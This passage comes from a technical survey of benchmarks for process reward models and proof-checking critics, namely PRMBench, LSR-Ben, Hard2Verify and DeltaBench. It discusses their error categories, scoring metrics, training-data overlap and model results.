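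The average solution has 13.4 steps, nearly twice as many as in ProcessBench, and 2.1 of them are marked as wrong. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees checked a tenth of the items and judged more than 92 per cent of those to be believable solutions with an error of the intended kind. If the rest of the set is similar, up to about 500 items are faulty. The volunteers judged each solution as a whole, so the labels on individual steps depend mainly on GPT-4o's own list.

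In one item that Song and colleagues use to illustrate models' mistakes, the list of wrong steps includes correct ones. The problem asks for a product of four terms containing cosines. The solution correctly reduces it to $\sin^2\frac{\pi}{8}\,\sin^2\frac{3\pi}{8}$, and GPT-4o then inserts a detour through the formula for a sum of sines. Every step of the detour is labelled wrong, including the formula, which is a true identity, and a later remark that the detour doesn't help. The step that gives the correct final answer, 1/8, is also labelled wrong. A model that accepts the identity is therefore marked down for a correct judgement.

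### The nine categories

Song and colleagues divide the categories into three groups. *Simplicity* covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. *Soundness* covers false steps that contradict an established fact, contradict another step, apply a rule outside the setting where it holds, or state a falsehood with great confidence. *Sensitivity* covers missing conditions, "deceptive" statements that differ subtly from true ones, and the alternative correct solutions, which a PRM should accept.

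Three of the planted flaws look like this:

- Redundant step: a solution that converts lire to dollars has already found that 1.50 / 1200 = 0.00125, and it calculates this again.
- Contradiction: a solution starts from $x^2 - x - 1 = 0$, which means that $x^2 = x + 1$, but later substitutes $x^2 = x - 1$.
- Missing condition: a solution replaces $(\sqrt{x-3})^2 = 5$ with $|x-3| = 5$ and accepts $x = -2$, for which the square root has no real value.

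### PRMScore

The PRM's threshold turns its score for each step into a pass or a flag. Song and colleagues then calculate two ordinary F1 scores over all the steps. The first, $F1_{\text{neg}}$, is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged steps that are flawed and the share of flawed steps that the PRM flags. The second, $F1$, does the same for passed steps and correct steps. PRMScore is their weighted sum:

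$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1 \cdot F1_{\text{neg}} + w_2 \cdot F1$$

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark built in a similar way, gives both weights as 0.5. Equal weights reproduce the published PRMBench results. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has an $F1_{\text{neg}}$ of 45.1 and an $F1$ of 91.4, giving a PRMScore of 68.2.

Unlike ProcessBench's balanced F1, PRMScore counts every step and takes a plain average instead of a harmonic mean, which makes it much more forgiving. Only about 16 per cent of the steps are flawed, so a model that marks every step correct gets an $F1$ of about 91 on correct steps, 0 on flawed ones, and a PRMScore of about 46. Flagging steps by coin toss would give about 43, although *PRMBENCH* lists random guessing at 50. Because a model can score about 46 without detecting any errors, the gap between 47 and 68 is larger than it looks.

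### Results at release

People scored 83.8 on PRMBench. The best models, o1-mini and an experimental "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0, both scored 68.8, just ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at 68.2. GPT-4o scored 66.8 and Math-Shepherd 47.0. The human score is rough, because three volunteers split 450 items and each category had only one judge. The o1-mini score comes from a sample of 394 items.

| Planted flaw | People | Mean of 14 PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Flawed steps it flagged |
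|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 5.4% |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 22.8% |
| Contradicts a fact | 84.8 | 61.5 | 73.7 | 50.6% |
| Contradicts another step | 85.0 | 58.1 | 71.1 | 54.5% |
| Rule from the wrong setting | 81.3 | 56.3 | 72.2 | 58.7% |
| Confident falsehood | 86.1 | 64.2 | 78.6 | 64.1% |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 24.1% |
| Deceptive statement | 82.1 | 59.5 | 71.2 | 44.3% |
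| None (alternative solutions) | 96.2 | 95.3 | 99.4 | – |

Many PRMs accept nearly every step as correct. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5 per cent of the correct steps but flagged only 21.2 per cent of the flawed ones. This bias does not lower a model's score in the last category, where a model that flags no steps gets full marks.

Song and colleagues conclude that simplicity is the hardest group for PRMs. Near-perfect scores on alternative solutions raise the average for sensitivity, which exaggerates the contrast between the two groups. Missing conditions are almost as hard for PRMs to detect as circular reasoning, and they matter more to anyone checking a proof.

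GPRM, the PRM that reads later steps as well as earlier ones, appears to have the top 2026 scores. Zhang and colleagues report 74.6 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 73.9 for the 4-billion-parameter version. The larger version scores 69.5 on redundant steps, far above any PRM in the original comparison, but only 65.9 on missing conditions. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 65.5 to 67.5 by training it further on planning puzzles, where a program can grade each move exactly.

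### Should a PRM punish redundancy?

Under Song and colleagues' definition, a redundant step does not affect correctness, but they count it as a flaw because it uses extra computation and makes the reasoning harder to follow. A redundant step is valid and rarely makes a correct answer less likely, so a PRM that estimates either validity or utility would not be expected to give it a low score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged only 5.4 per cent of redundant steps, but it may have been working as its developers intended.

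Training data can have the same effect on PRMs. Song and colleagues say that PRM800K's "neutral" label often corresponds to redundancy, and Pisano and Navigli note that a widely used PRM800K-trained model treats neutral steps as correct. That model therefore learned to accept redundant steps, which PRMBench labels as errors.

Critic models also have an advantage here because they are prompted to give two scores per step, one for validity and one for redundancy, while most PRMs produce only one. ReasonEval, which has a separate redundancy score, did best on redundant steps among the original PRMs, with 61.0 for its 7-billion-parameter version. The critic models' advantage affects one of the benchmark's main conclusions, that even the best open PRMs lag behind leading general-purpose models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the highest soundness average of any model tested, 73.9, and fell behind only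 because of simplicity, where it averaged 54.6 against 66.2 for the Gemini model.

Checking steps are also labelled inconsistently. In the lire problem, a "let's double-check" step that repeats a multiplication counts as an error. In one of the alternative solutions, QwQ finds the price of a pencil and substitutes it back into both equations, and those steps count as correct. Substituting back is a better check than repeating a multiplication, but both fit the definition of redundancy, a step that could be removed without affecting correctness. A PRM trained to penalise such steps might discourage a policy from checking its work.

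Reporting redundancy separately would make more sense. A developer who wants shorter solutions could then use the redundancy score, and one who wants to know whether a PRM catches false steps could ignore it. Circular reasoning should not be grouped with redundancy, because it is a logical error. In the published example, the solution assumes the value it is supposed to derive and then "confirms" it.

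### Planted and natural errors

Song and colleagues planted errors because it gave them control. Earlier benchmarks did not separate kinds of error, so they could not be used to show that a PRM catches false statements but overlooks missing conditions. With natural errors, such a difference might also arise because one kind occurs mostly on harder problems. The eight flawed categories in PRMBench have 750 to 758 items each, their questions are of similar length, and the same problems recur across them. The lire problem alone supplies examples for three categories. If a PRM scores 79 on confident falsehoods and 60 on missing conditions, the gap is unlikely to come from differences in the underlying problems.

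The disadvantage is that some planted errors don't resemble anything a policy would write. In the contradiction example, the flawed step begins "Incorrectly substitute", so a PRM could flag it from the first word. In another item, the solution reaches the correct dollar amount and then adds a 10 per cent transaction fee that isn't in the problem. Natural errors are usually harder to spot because they occur in a policy's attempts at a correct solution.

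Other items are more realistic, including one with an error that a policy could easily make. The original solution uses a counterexample to refute a false claim about three-dimensional vector functions. The modified solution "proves" the claim by extending the mean value theorem to vector functions. The theorem holds for each component, but not necessarily at the same point.

Results on the two kinds of error can differ widely. Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B score almost the same on PRMBench, at 65.1 and 65.5. Pisano and Navigli list them at 53.6 and 77.6 on the MATH subset of ProcessBench, which takes its problems from the same collection as PRMBench but has natural errors. The different scoring rules may account for some of this gap, but a PRMBench score is still a poor guide to how well a PRM finds the errors that models actually make.

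### The overlap with PRM800K

PRMBench draws on both the training and test sets of PRM800K. A PRM trained on PRM800K may therefore have seen the problem and most of the correct steps, with their labels. It could score well by treating any unfamiliar step as a likely error. Pisano and Navigli exclude PRM800K-trained models from their PRMBench comparison because of this overlap.

The published scores show no sign of a large benefit from the overlap. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 58.3 for a Qwen model trained on PRM800K, seven points below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has the same base model but different training data. The overlap may still have raised the PRM800K model's score, and the neutral labels may have lowered it. For PRMs with undisclosed training data, such as Skywork's, outsiders can't tell whether there is an overlap.

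GPRM's developers also used hard examples from PRM800K in the second stage of training. This can explain very little of the model's lead, because the 4-billion-parameter version had already reached 72.9 after the first stage and gained only one point in the second. The first stage may matter more, because the team injected errors into correct solutions from another dataset and so trained GPRM on the same sort of artificial mistake that PRMBench tests. The small GPRM beats o1-mini by 5 points on PRMBench but trails it by almost 14 on the natural errors of ProcessBench.

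*Socratic-PRMBench* avoids the overlap by taking its problems from other collections, including GSM8K and OlympiadBench. GPT-4o again inserted the errors, this time of 20 types across six patterns of reasoning, such as splitting a problem into parts or verifying a result. On the benchmark's 2,995 solutions, the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 68.0, while o3-mini scored 75.7. Li and colleagues also found redundancy harder to detect than other flaws.

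The weaker PRMs, however, ranked very differently. Math-Shepherd scored 64.4, compared with 47.0 on PRMBench, and Skywork-PRM-7B scored 43.6, compared with 65.1. In Li and colleagues' test, Skywork's model flagged 93 per cent of the flawed steps but passed only 23 per cent of the correct ones. *PRMBENCH* itself reports a second score for this model, 36.2, with similar over-flagging. The likely cause is a different threshold. If so, PRMScore depends on the choice of threshold at least as much as balanced F1 does.

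### Typed errors in science and logic

A benchmark can also record types of error without planting the errors. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people classify the errors that models made on their own in 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. The science problems cover biology, physics, chemistry and computer science. The logic problems cover deduction, induction, analogy, abduction (finding the cause that best explains an observation) and mixtures of these. Fifteen models wrote the solutions, including versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, so the range of styles is wider than in ProcessBench.

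Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution, classified it and explained it. Those who disagreed read each other's explanations and could revise their answers over two rounds. The team kept a solution if at least two annotators then agreed, and discarded about 15 per cent overall. Some labels remain debatable. One annotator still dissented after the discussion in 36.5 per cent of flawed solutions to mixed logic problems.

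LSR-Ben uses the first-error task and balanced F1, so its scores are directly comparable with those on ProcessBench:

| Model | ProcessBench | Biology | Physics | Deduction | LSR-Ben average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 24.4 | 34.4 | 22.1 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 33.6 | 48.7 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 44.3 | 31.0 | 11.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 47.3 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 50.1 |
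| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 49.9 | 61.5 | 44.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 48.3 | 63.8 |

The best PRM loses more than half its score outside mathematics. Its worst result is on abduction, where it locates only 4.5 per cent of the errors. VersaPRM, a far smaller model trained on several subjects, is much weaker in mathematics but scores nearly as high outside it. The scores of general language models also fall outside mathematics, but by less. The figures in the table are for models with extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on raises GPT-5.5's score from 50.1 to 58.9 but barely changes Gemini's.

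Tests with planted errors had not shown this drop. Song and colleagues also made versions of PRMBench for physics, chemistry and biology, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored between 71.1 and 73.7 on them, higher than its 68.2 in mathematics. More than a third of the steps in these versions are flawed, but that doesn't explain the higher scores, because the model would have scored about 67 with the accuracies it showed in mathematics. LSR-Ben also differs from these versions in its problems and scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting errors. Still, a developer who relied on the planted versions would have expected this PRM to work well in science.

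To compare error types, Sun and colleagues counted how often the four best PRMs and the four best language models missed the first error after accepting all the steps before it. The PRMs missed 67 per cent of knowledge errors, such as a false statement about biology, and between 50 and 55 per cent of logical errors, miscalculations and contradictions of the problem's facts. One would expect this from models trained mostly on mathematics, since a false claim about biology can still fit the rest of the argument.

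The four language models missed 29 per cent of knowledge errors. On average they did worst on miscalculations, missing 36 per cent. GPT-5.5 missed 43 per cent of miscalculations, but DeepSeek-V3.2 missed only 19 per cent, its lowest rate for any of the four main error types.

The language models also flagged a step before the real error more often than the PRMs did, in 29 per cent of flawed solutions compared with 23 per cent. GPT-5.5 did so in 42 per cent. A filter would still reject those solutions, even though early flags earn no credit under balanced F1.

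## Hard2Verify: proofs written by stronger models

Hard2Verify is a set of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of them proofs, in which people marked every step correct or incorrect. Pandit, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce released it in October 2025 with the paper *Hard2Verify*, and presented it at ACL in July 2026. Its problems are harder than those in ProcessBench, and much stronger models wrote the solutions. Most of the problems have no final answer to compare with a key, so a verifier has to check the argument itself.

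### Choosing and marking the proofs

Hard2Verify uses 80 problems from ten competitions. Almost half come from the 2023 and 2024 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which became public in July 2024 and July 2025, and the rest from contests such as the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. The prompt asked for a formal proof with a tag around each step, so the models set their own step boundaries. Removing solutions that were garbled or crammed the argument into a few long steps left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5 per cent answer open-ended questions, compared with about 10 per cent in ProcessBench.

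Marking took more than 500 hours. The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent an average of 90 minutes on each solution, and reviewers then went over it in three further rounds. Annotators had the official solutions and could use mathematical software, the internet and language models. An annotator who consults a language model may adopt its verdict, which would favour similar models in the test.

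The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 4 of those in 72 attempts.

Pandit and colleagues applied a strict rule that a step resting on an earlier mistake, like step 2 of the baker's solution, is also wrong. This rule determines how to label the steps after a mistake, which ProcessBench does not specify, and explains why the 158 flawed solutions contain about five wrong steps each. A critic model can receive the rule in its prompt, but a PRM that outputs only a number can't, so the PRM may score lower for judging a later deduction on its own merits.

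The standard for a single step is strict too. If a step cites a theorem, the theorem's conditions must hold, and if it describes a second case as "similar", the annotator has to confirm that the case is similar. When a proof overlooks a case, no single step contains the mistake, so annotators mark the last step wrong.

### Three tasks

Hard2Verify tests verifiers on three tasks using the same solutions. In the *step* task, the verifier labels every step. In the *response* task, it judges whether the whole solution is correct. This verdict comes from its step labels, so rejecting any step counts as rejecting the solution. The third task, taken from ProcessBench, is to find the first error. Pandit and colleagues score all three with balanced F1.

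| Model | Type | Each step | Whole response | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | critic | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | critic | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | critic | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | critic | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | critic | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
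| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B's score falls from 58.0 to 2.5; it accepted 41 of the 42 correct Hard2Verify solutions but found the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones.

The PRM figures are less precise than the others. The team tuned each PRM's threshold on 100 of the 200 solutions, and the 72-billion-parameter PRM's percentages are consistent with a test on 100 solutions, 18 of them correct. With a test set of that size, its first-error score has a standard error of about 5 points. This is small compared with the 41-point fall, but large enough that the order of the two Qwen PRMs could be due to chance.

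### Accepting nearly every step

The weaker critics fail because they accept almost everything. In the step task, GPT-5 accepted 94 per cent of the correct steps and caught 79 per cent of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 98 per cent of the correct steps but caught only 44 per cent of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1 caught 14 per cent of the wrong steps, and Llama-3.3-70B caught 10 per cent. As critics get weaker, their accuracy on correct steps approaches 100 per cent but their accuracy on wrong steps falls towards zero, so their Balanced F1 drops sharply.

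The incorrect steps that verifiers accept are often claims with too little support. In a solution to problem A6 from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions are equal at a single point and then treated them as the same polynomial, with matching coefficients. That doesn't follow, because $x^2$ and $2x$ are equal at $x = 2$ but are different polynomials. The annotators caught the mistake, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

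The PRMs fail in a different way. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught only 22 per cent of the wrong steps, but it rejected 78 per cent of the flawed solutions because one low score is enough to reject a solution. It also rejected 44 per cent of the correct ones. It found the first error in only 28 per cent of all flawed solutions, because it picked the wrong step in most of those it rejected. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 96 per cent of the flawed solutions and 82 per cent of the correct ones, so its verdict is nearly useless for telling them apart.

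*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a lenient critic fails to detect errors or detects them without reporting them. The researchers compared runs in which the critic correctly rejected a wrong step with runs in which it accepted one, and took the average difference between its internal activations just before it began to discuss that step. Adding this difference during a new check makes the critic stricter without any training. The full method, which adds it only where it seems necessary, raised the share of first errors that FARE-20B, a trained verifier, found on Hard2Verify from 28.5 to 37.3 per cent. FARE-20B also accepted more correct solutions. Some of its misses were therefore errors it had detected but not reported. For Qwen3-8B the share rose only from 18.0 to 21.5 per cent, so most of that model's misses probably come from weak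 mathematical ability.

### What guessing would score

Pandit and colleagues write that the Qwen PRMs do significantly worse than random guessing at finding the first error. They take random guessing to be 50 per cent accuracy on both correct and flawed solutions, which gives a balanced F1 of 50. Tossing a coin for each step does give 50 in the step task. In the first-error task, however, a guesser has to choose among all $n$ steps and "no error", and a uniform guess is right with probability

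$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The solutions in Hard2Verify average 9.3 steps, so choosing at random among the steps and "no error" is right about 10 per cent of the time on both correct and flawed solutions, which gives a balanced F1 of about 10. Answering "no error" a quarter of the time and otherwise picking a step at random raises the F1 to about 12.

By this standard, the 72-billion-parameter PRM's score of 37.3 is poor but well above chance. The two Skywork PRMs, at 8.4 and 7.5, do no better than guessing. Llama-3.3-70B scores below chance because it almost always outputs "no error".

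### What caused the fall

The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 doesn't measure the effect of policy shift, because several other things changed at the same time. PRMs that learned from the solutions of older, weaker models now have to score GPT-5's, but the problems are also harder, most of them ask for proofs, and the annotators were stricter. The solutions are longer as well. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, measured an average of about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 760 on the olympiad subsets of ProcessBench.

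Other results help to separate the causes. Zhou and colleagues ran several critics on both benchmarks, with these first-error scores:

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3 | 61.8 | 48.6 | 43.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.2 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 74.8 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 29.1 |

Llama loses 37 points between the easiest and hardest subsets of ProcessBench, where the labelling rules stay the same and the policies change only slightly. It loses another 35 points between Omni-MATH and Hard2Verify. Much of the total drop therefore seems to be due to difficulty.

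Qwen3-8B's drop needs a different explanation. The model loses only 6 points across the subsets of ProcessBench but 37 on Hard2Verify, even though Zhou and colleagues switched on its extended reasoning only for Hard2Verify. Its training data may have included ProcessBench's problems, which have been public for years. Wang, Singh and colleagues warn that a verifier may have memorized their solutions during training. If so, Qwen3-8B's ProcessBench scores overstate how well it checks unfamiliar work.

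The policy itself has some effect on how hard mistakes are to catch. In Hard2Verify, three policies answered nearly the same problems and the same annotators marked the results. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 acted as critics, all three caught Claude's mistakes most easily, and Claude was also the weakest of the three policies. Stronger policies seem to make subtler mistakes, which is a reason to expect PRMs to do worse as policies improve.

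The stricter standard of justification can explain a lower first-error score, but the rule about steps that rest on earlier mistakes can't, because it affects only the steps after the first error. GPT-5 rejects at least one step in 94 per cent of the flawed solutions, but its first rejected step matches the annotators' in only 68 per cent. In about a quarter of the flawed solutions, then, GPT-5 rejects the proof but places the first error at a different step from the annotators. Some of these differences may be about how much justification a step needs.

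Open-ended problems put PRMs at a particular disadvantage. The Qwen team built its PRM training data using Monte Carlo labelling, which needs a final answer to check, so these PRMs probably learned little from proofs. To isolate the effect of the policy, someone would have to collect solutions to the same problems from old and new models and mark them all under the same rules.

### Asking for the first error or for every label

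A tester can ask a critic for the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench, or ask it to label every step and then use the first one it marks incorrect. Pandit and colleagues tried both methods with 23 critics. Labelling every step raised the first-error scores of 12 critics and lowered those of the other 11. The strongest critics mostly gained, with GPT-5 rising from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8. Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6, and GPT-4.1 from 21.3 to 11.9.

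Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the model is good enough to judge the steps. The result also makes it less likely that different prompts explain o1-mini's lead over newer models on ProcessBench. The newer models had to label every step, which usually helped strong critics on Hard2Verify.

### Longer checks and repeated checks

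Models check proofs better when they reason for longer. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120B's score on the step task from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's score rose by about 12 per cent in relative terms.

In the same experiments, Pandit and colleagues sampled up to 16 low-effort checks from gpt-oss-20B and took a majority vote on each step, which made almost no difference. They reason that checking a proof is sequential, so spending more time on each step helps more than combining several quick checks.

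Later experiments suggest that the problem was the vote. Wang, Singh and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B three times on each solution and combined the results in different ways:

| Method | Wrong steps found | Share of flags that are right | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 52–55% | 85–87% | 67–69 |
| Majority vote | 52% | 87% | 67.4 |
| Flag a step if any check does | 74% | 81% | 80.2 |
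| Discussion among the three | 79% | 81% | 82.3 |

A majority vote among three checks helps little when each check misses about half of the wrong steps, because two checks have to catch the same one. Flagging a step when any check objects works much better. If the three checks missed steps independently, they would together find about 90 per cent of the wrong steps. They found 74 per cent, so repeated runs of one model miss many of the same steps.

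Voting can make a verifier more lenient. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, combining eight checks by Qwen3-8B raised the share of correct solutions it accepted from 79 to 92 per cent, but the share of first errors it found rose only from 18.0 to 18.8 per cent.

When every objection is accepted, false alarms accumulate. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used this rule with eight checks by GPT-5.4 mini and found about 90 per cent of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. To limit false alarms, they had the model rewrite each proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each module separately. This found about as many errors as reading the whole proof, with fewer false alarms.

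### Models checking their own proofs

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted correct steps more often in their own solutions than in those of other models. Gemini accepted 93 per cent of its own correct steps but 85 per cent of GPT-5's. It was also worse at catching its own mistakes than other models' mistakes. Favouritism may contribute, but at least part of the reason must be that Gemini's mistakes were subtle, because GPT-5 also found them the hardest to catch.

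Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right with the share of its own steps it judged correctly. The second share was almost always higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

This comparison is a weak test, because a verifier can match the solving score by accepting every step without reading it. If 60 per cent of the steps in a solution are correct, that verifier judges 60 per cent of them correctly. A higher checking score therefore shows only that the model does better than blind acceptance. The strict rule also lowers the solving score, because one early mistake can make many later steps wrong.

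### Newer models

In August 2026 Wang, Singh and colleagues published step-task scores for models released earlier that year. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 69.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 the year before, so Gemini got worse if the scores are taken at face value.

The prompt is a more likely cause. Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step. Wang, Singh and colleagues asked for a list of defects and told the model to discard any it could not describe specifically, which makes it easy to leave out a suspicious step. They compared the two prompts only on GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the original and 83.9 with theirs. But gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 in the original study and between 65 and 69 in theirs. The low scores of the Claude and Gemini models may therefore reflect the prompt as much as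 their ability to check proofs. GPT-5.4's 85.3 is almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8, so there is no sign of progress on this task between those two models.

### Later benchmarks of proof checking

In a long proof, the first error may be an easily fixed slip in notation, while the flaw that invalidates the argument comes much later. Recording only the first error, or treating all errors alike, hides this difference. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read each proof to the end and separate *fatal* errors, which invalidate the argument, from *recoverable* ones. Their VerifierBench contains 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. The team favoured proofs on which an open model's verdicts varied across repeated checks, so the set is harder to judge than a random sample.

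Kong and colleagues first score whether a model accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. They then score it again, giving credit only if its explanation and the error location it gives also agree with the experts'. Another language model makes this comparison, and its judgements matched those of human experts 96.7 per cent of the time.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with explanation |
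|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Accepting invalid proofs is therefore still a problem in 2026, even for models that write good proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at proving the undergraduate problems, yet it accepted more than 60 per cent of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance by treating a conventional omission as an error. About a quarter of its correct rejections no longer count as correct when the explanation is graded too.

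A comparison by Kong and colleagues qualifies Pandit and colleagues' suggestion that a verifier needs a certain level of problem-solving ability. It measured how well eleven models write and check proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems. Proving ability had a rank correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs but −0.49 with accepting valid ones, and only 0.21 with balanced F1. Better provers seem to be stricter markers, rejecting more valid proofs as well as more invalid ones. All eleven are general language models used as critics, or models closely related to them, so the comparison doesn't show how well a PRM that outputs only scores would perform.

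Other benchmarks use research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, and a second set of 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. The errors in the papers are a demanding test because professional mathematicians had missed them. But the papers' labels cover only the errors that authors disclosed, so any other error a verifier finds counts as a false alarm. On these papers, checking a proof's modules separately found many more errors than reading the whole proof, whereas on Hard2Verify the two methods found about the same number.

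*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the invalid ones. The paper's own method treats every step as unproven until the model can fill in the details, and re-examines any step it flags as wrong. The method still failed to verify 3 of the valid proofs. With so few proofs, one different verdict would change these rates considerably.

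*FaithSieve* (2026) keeps the first-error task but reports two accuracies: how often a verifier correctly judges whether a proof is valid, and how often it also locates the first error if there is one. Reporting both makes it easy to spot a verifier like Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which rejects most flawed proofs but usually points to the wrong step.

Formal proof checkers could reduce the judgement needed for labelling. But when a formal check of a whole proof fails, the argument may be wrong, the translation into formal language may be wrong, or the program searching for a formal proof may have failed to find one. *ProofGap* (2026) turns individual steps of a written solution into separate formal tasks, so that each failure points to a particular step.

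## DeltaBench: errors in long chains of thought

DeltaBench is a set of 1,236 long outputs from reasoning models, in which human annotators labeled the sections that contain errors. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, February 2025) introduced it when most PRMs had been trained only on short, orderly solutions. The outputs come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They average 4,418 tokens, about twice the length of a Hard2Verify proof, and the longest has 13,246. Of the outputs, 562 are on mathematics, 373 are on programming, and the rest cover physics, chemistry, biology and general reasoning, such as logic puzzles.

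### Why sections replaced steps

Splitting a long chain of thought at blank lines produces more steps than a person can reasonably label, and many are too small to be meaningful. He et al. had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. They then subdivided any section with more than 50 steps. The average output has 16 sections and the longest has 53.

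Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees labelled each section for correctness and for usefulness (whether it helps reach the right answer). They also marked changes of strategy, reflections, and whether each reflection worked. If a section was wrong, they recorded its first wrong step, explained the error and corrected it. Three people annotated each output and two more reviewed it. The labelling cost about $15 per output.

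DeltaBench labels the same text for correctness, which measures validity, and for usefulness, which approximates utility. On average, 27 per cent of the sections were not useful, and about two-thirds of the reflections did not help. The main scores use only the correctness labels.

DeltaBench consists mostly of failed attempts, because the team first checked about 16,100 outputs automatically, by comparing answers or running code, and sent the ones that seemed wrong to the annotators. Its scores can therefore show how well a PRM finds errors in failed attempts, but they give little evidence of how often the PRM would reject a successful one.

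### Scoring every wrong section

A critic model receives the whole output and has to list all the wrong sections. DeltaBench scores the critic on each output by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sections that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong sections that the critic flags). Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores over all outputs.

A critic that flags every section scores quite well under this rule. If 3 of an output's 16 sections are wrong, it has a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 19 per cent and an F1 of 32. On ProcessBench, a model that rejects every solution scores 0.

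PRMs need a threshold. He and colleagues did not want to take one from ProcessBench, where the text is so different, so they calculated it from each PRM's own scores on DeltaBench. With $\mu$ as the mean of those scores and $\sigma$ as their standard deviation, a section counts as wrong if its score falls below

$$t = \mu - \sigma$$

If the scores are normally distributed, this cutoff flags about 16 per cent of sections, or two to three in an average output, whether the PRM is excellent or scores at random.

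PRM scores are often far from normally distributed, and the rule can then fail completely. Suppose a PRM gives 0.1 to 70 per cent of sections and 0.9 to the other 30 per cent. The mean is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so subtracting one from the other puts the threshold below zero, and the PRM flags nothing.

HitRate@k avoids the threshold by looking only at the order of the scores. It takes the $k$ sections with the lowest scores, $S_k$, and compares them with the set of wrong sections, $E$:

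$$\text{HitRate@}k = \frac{|S_k \cap E|}{\min(k, |E|)}$$

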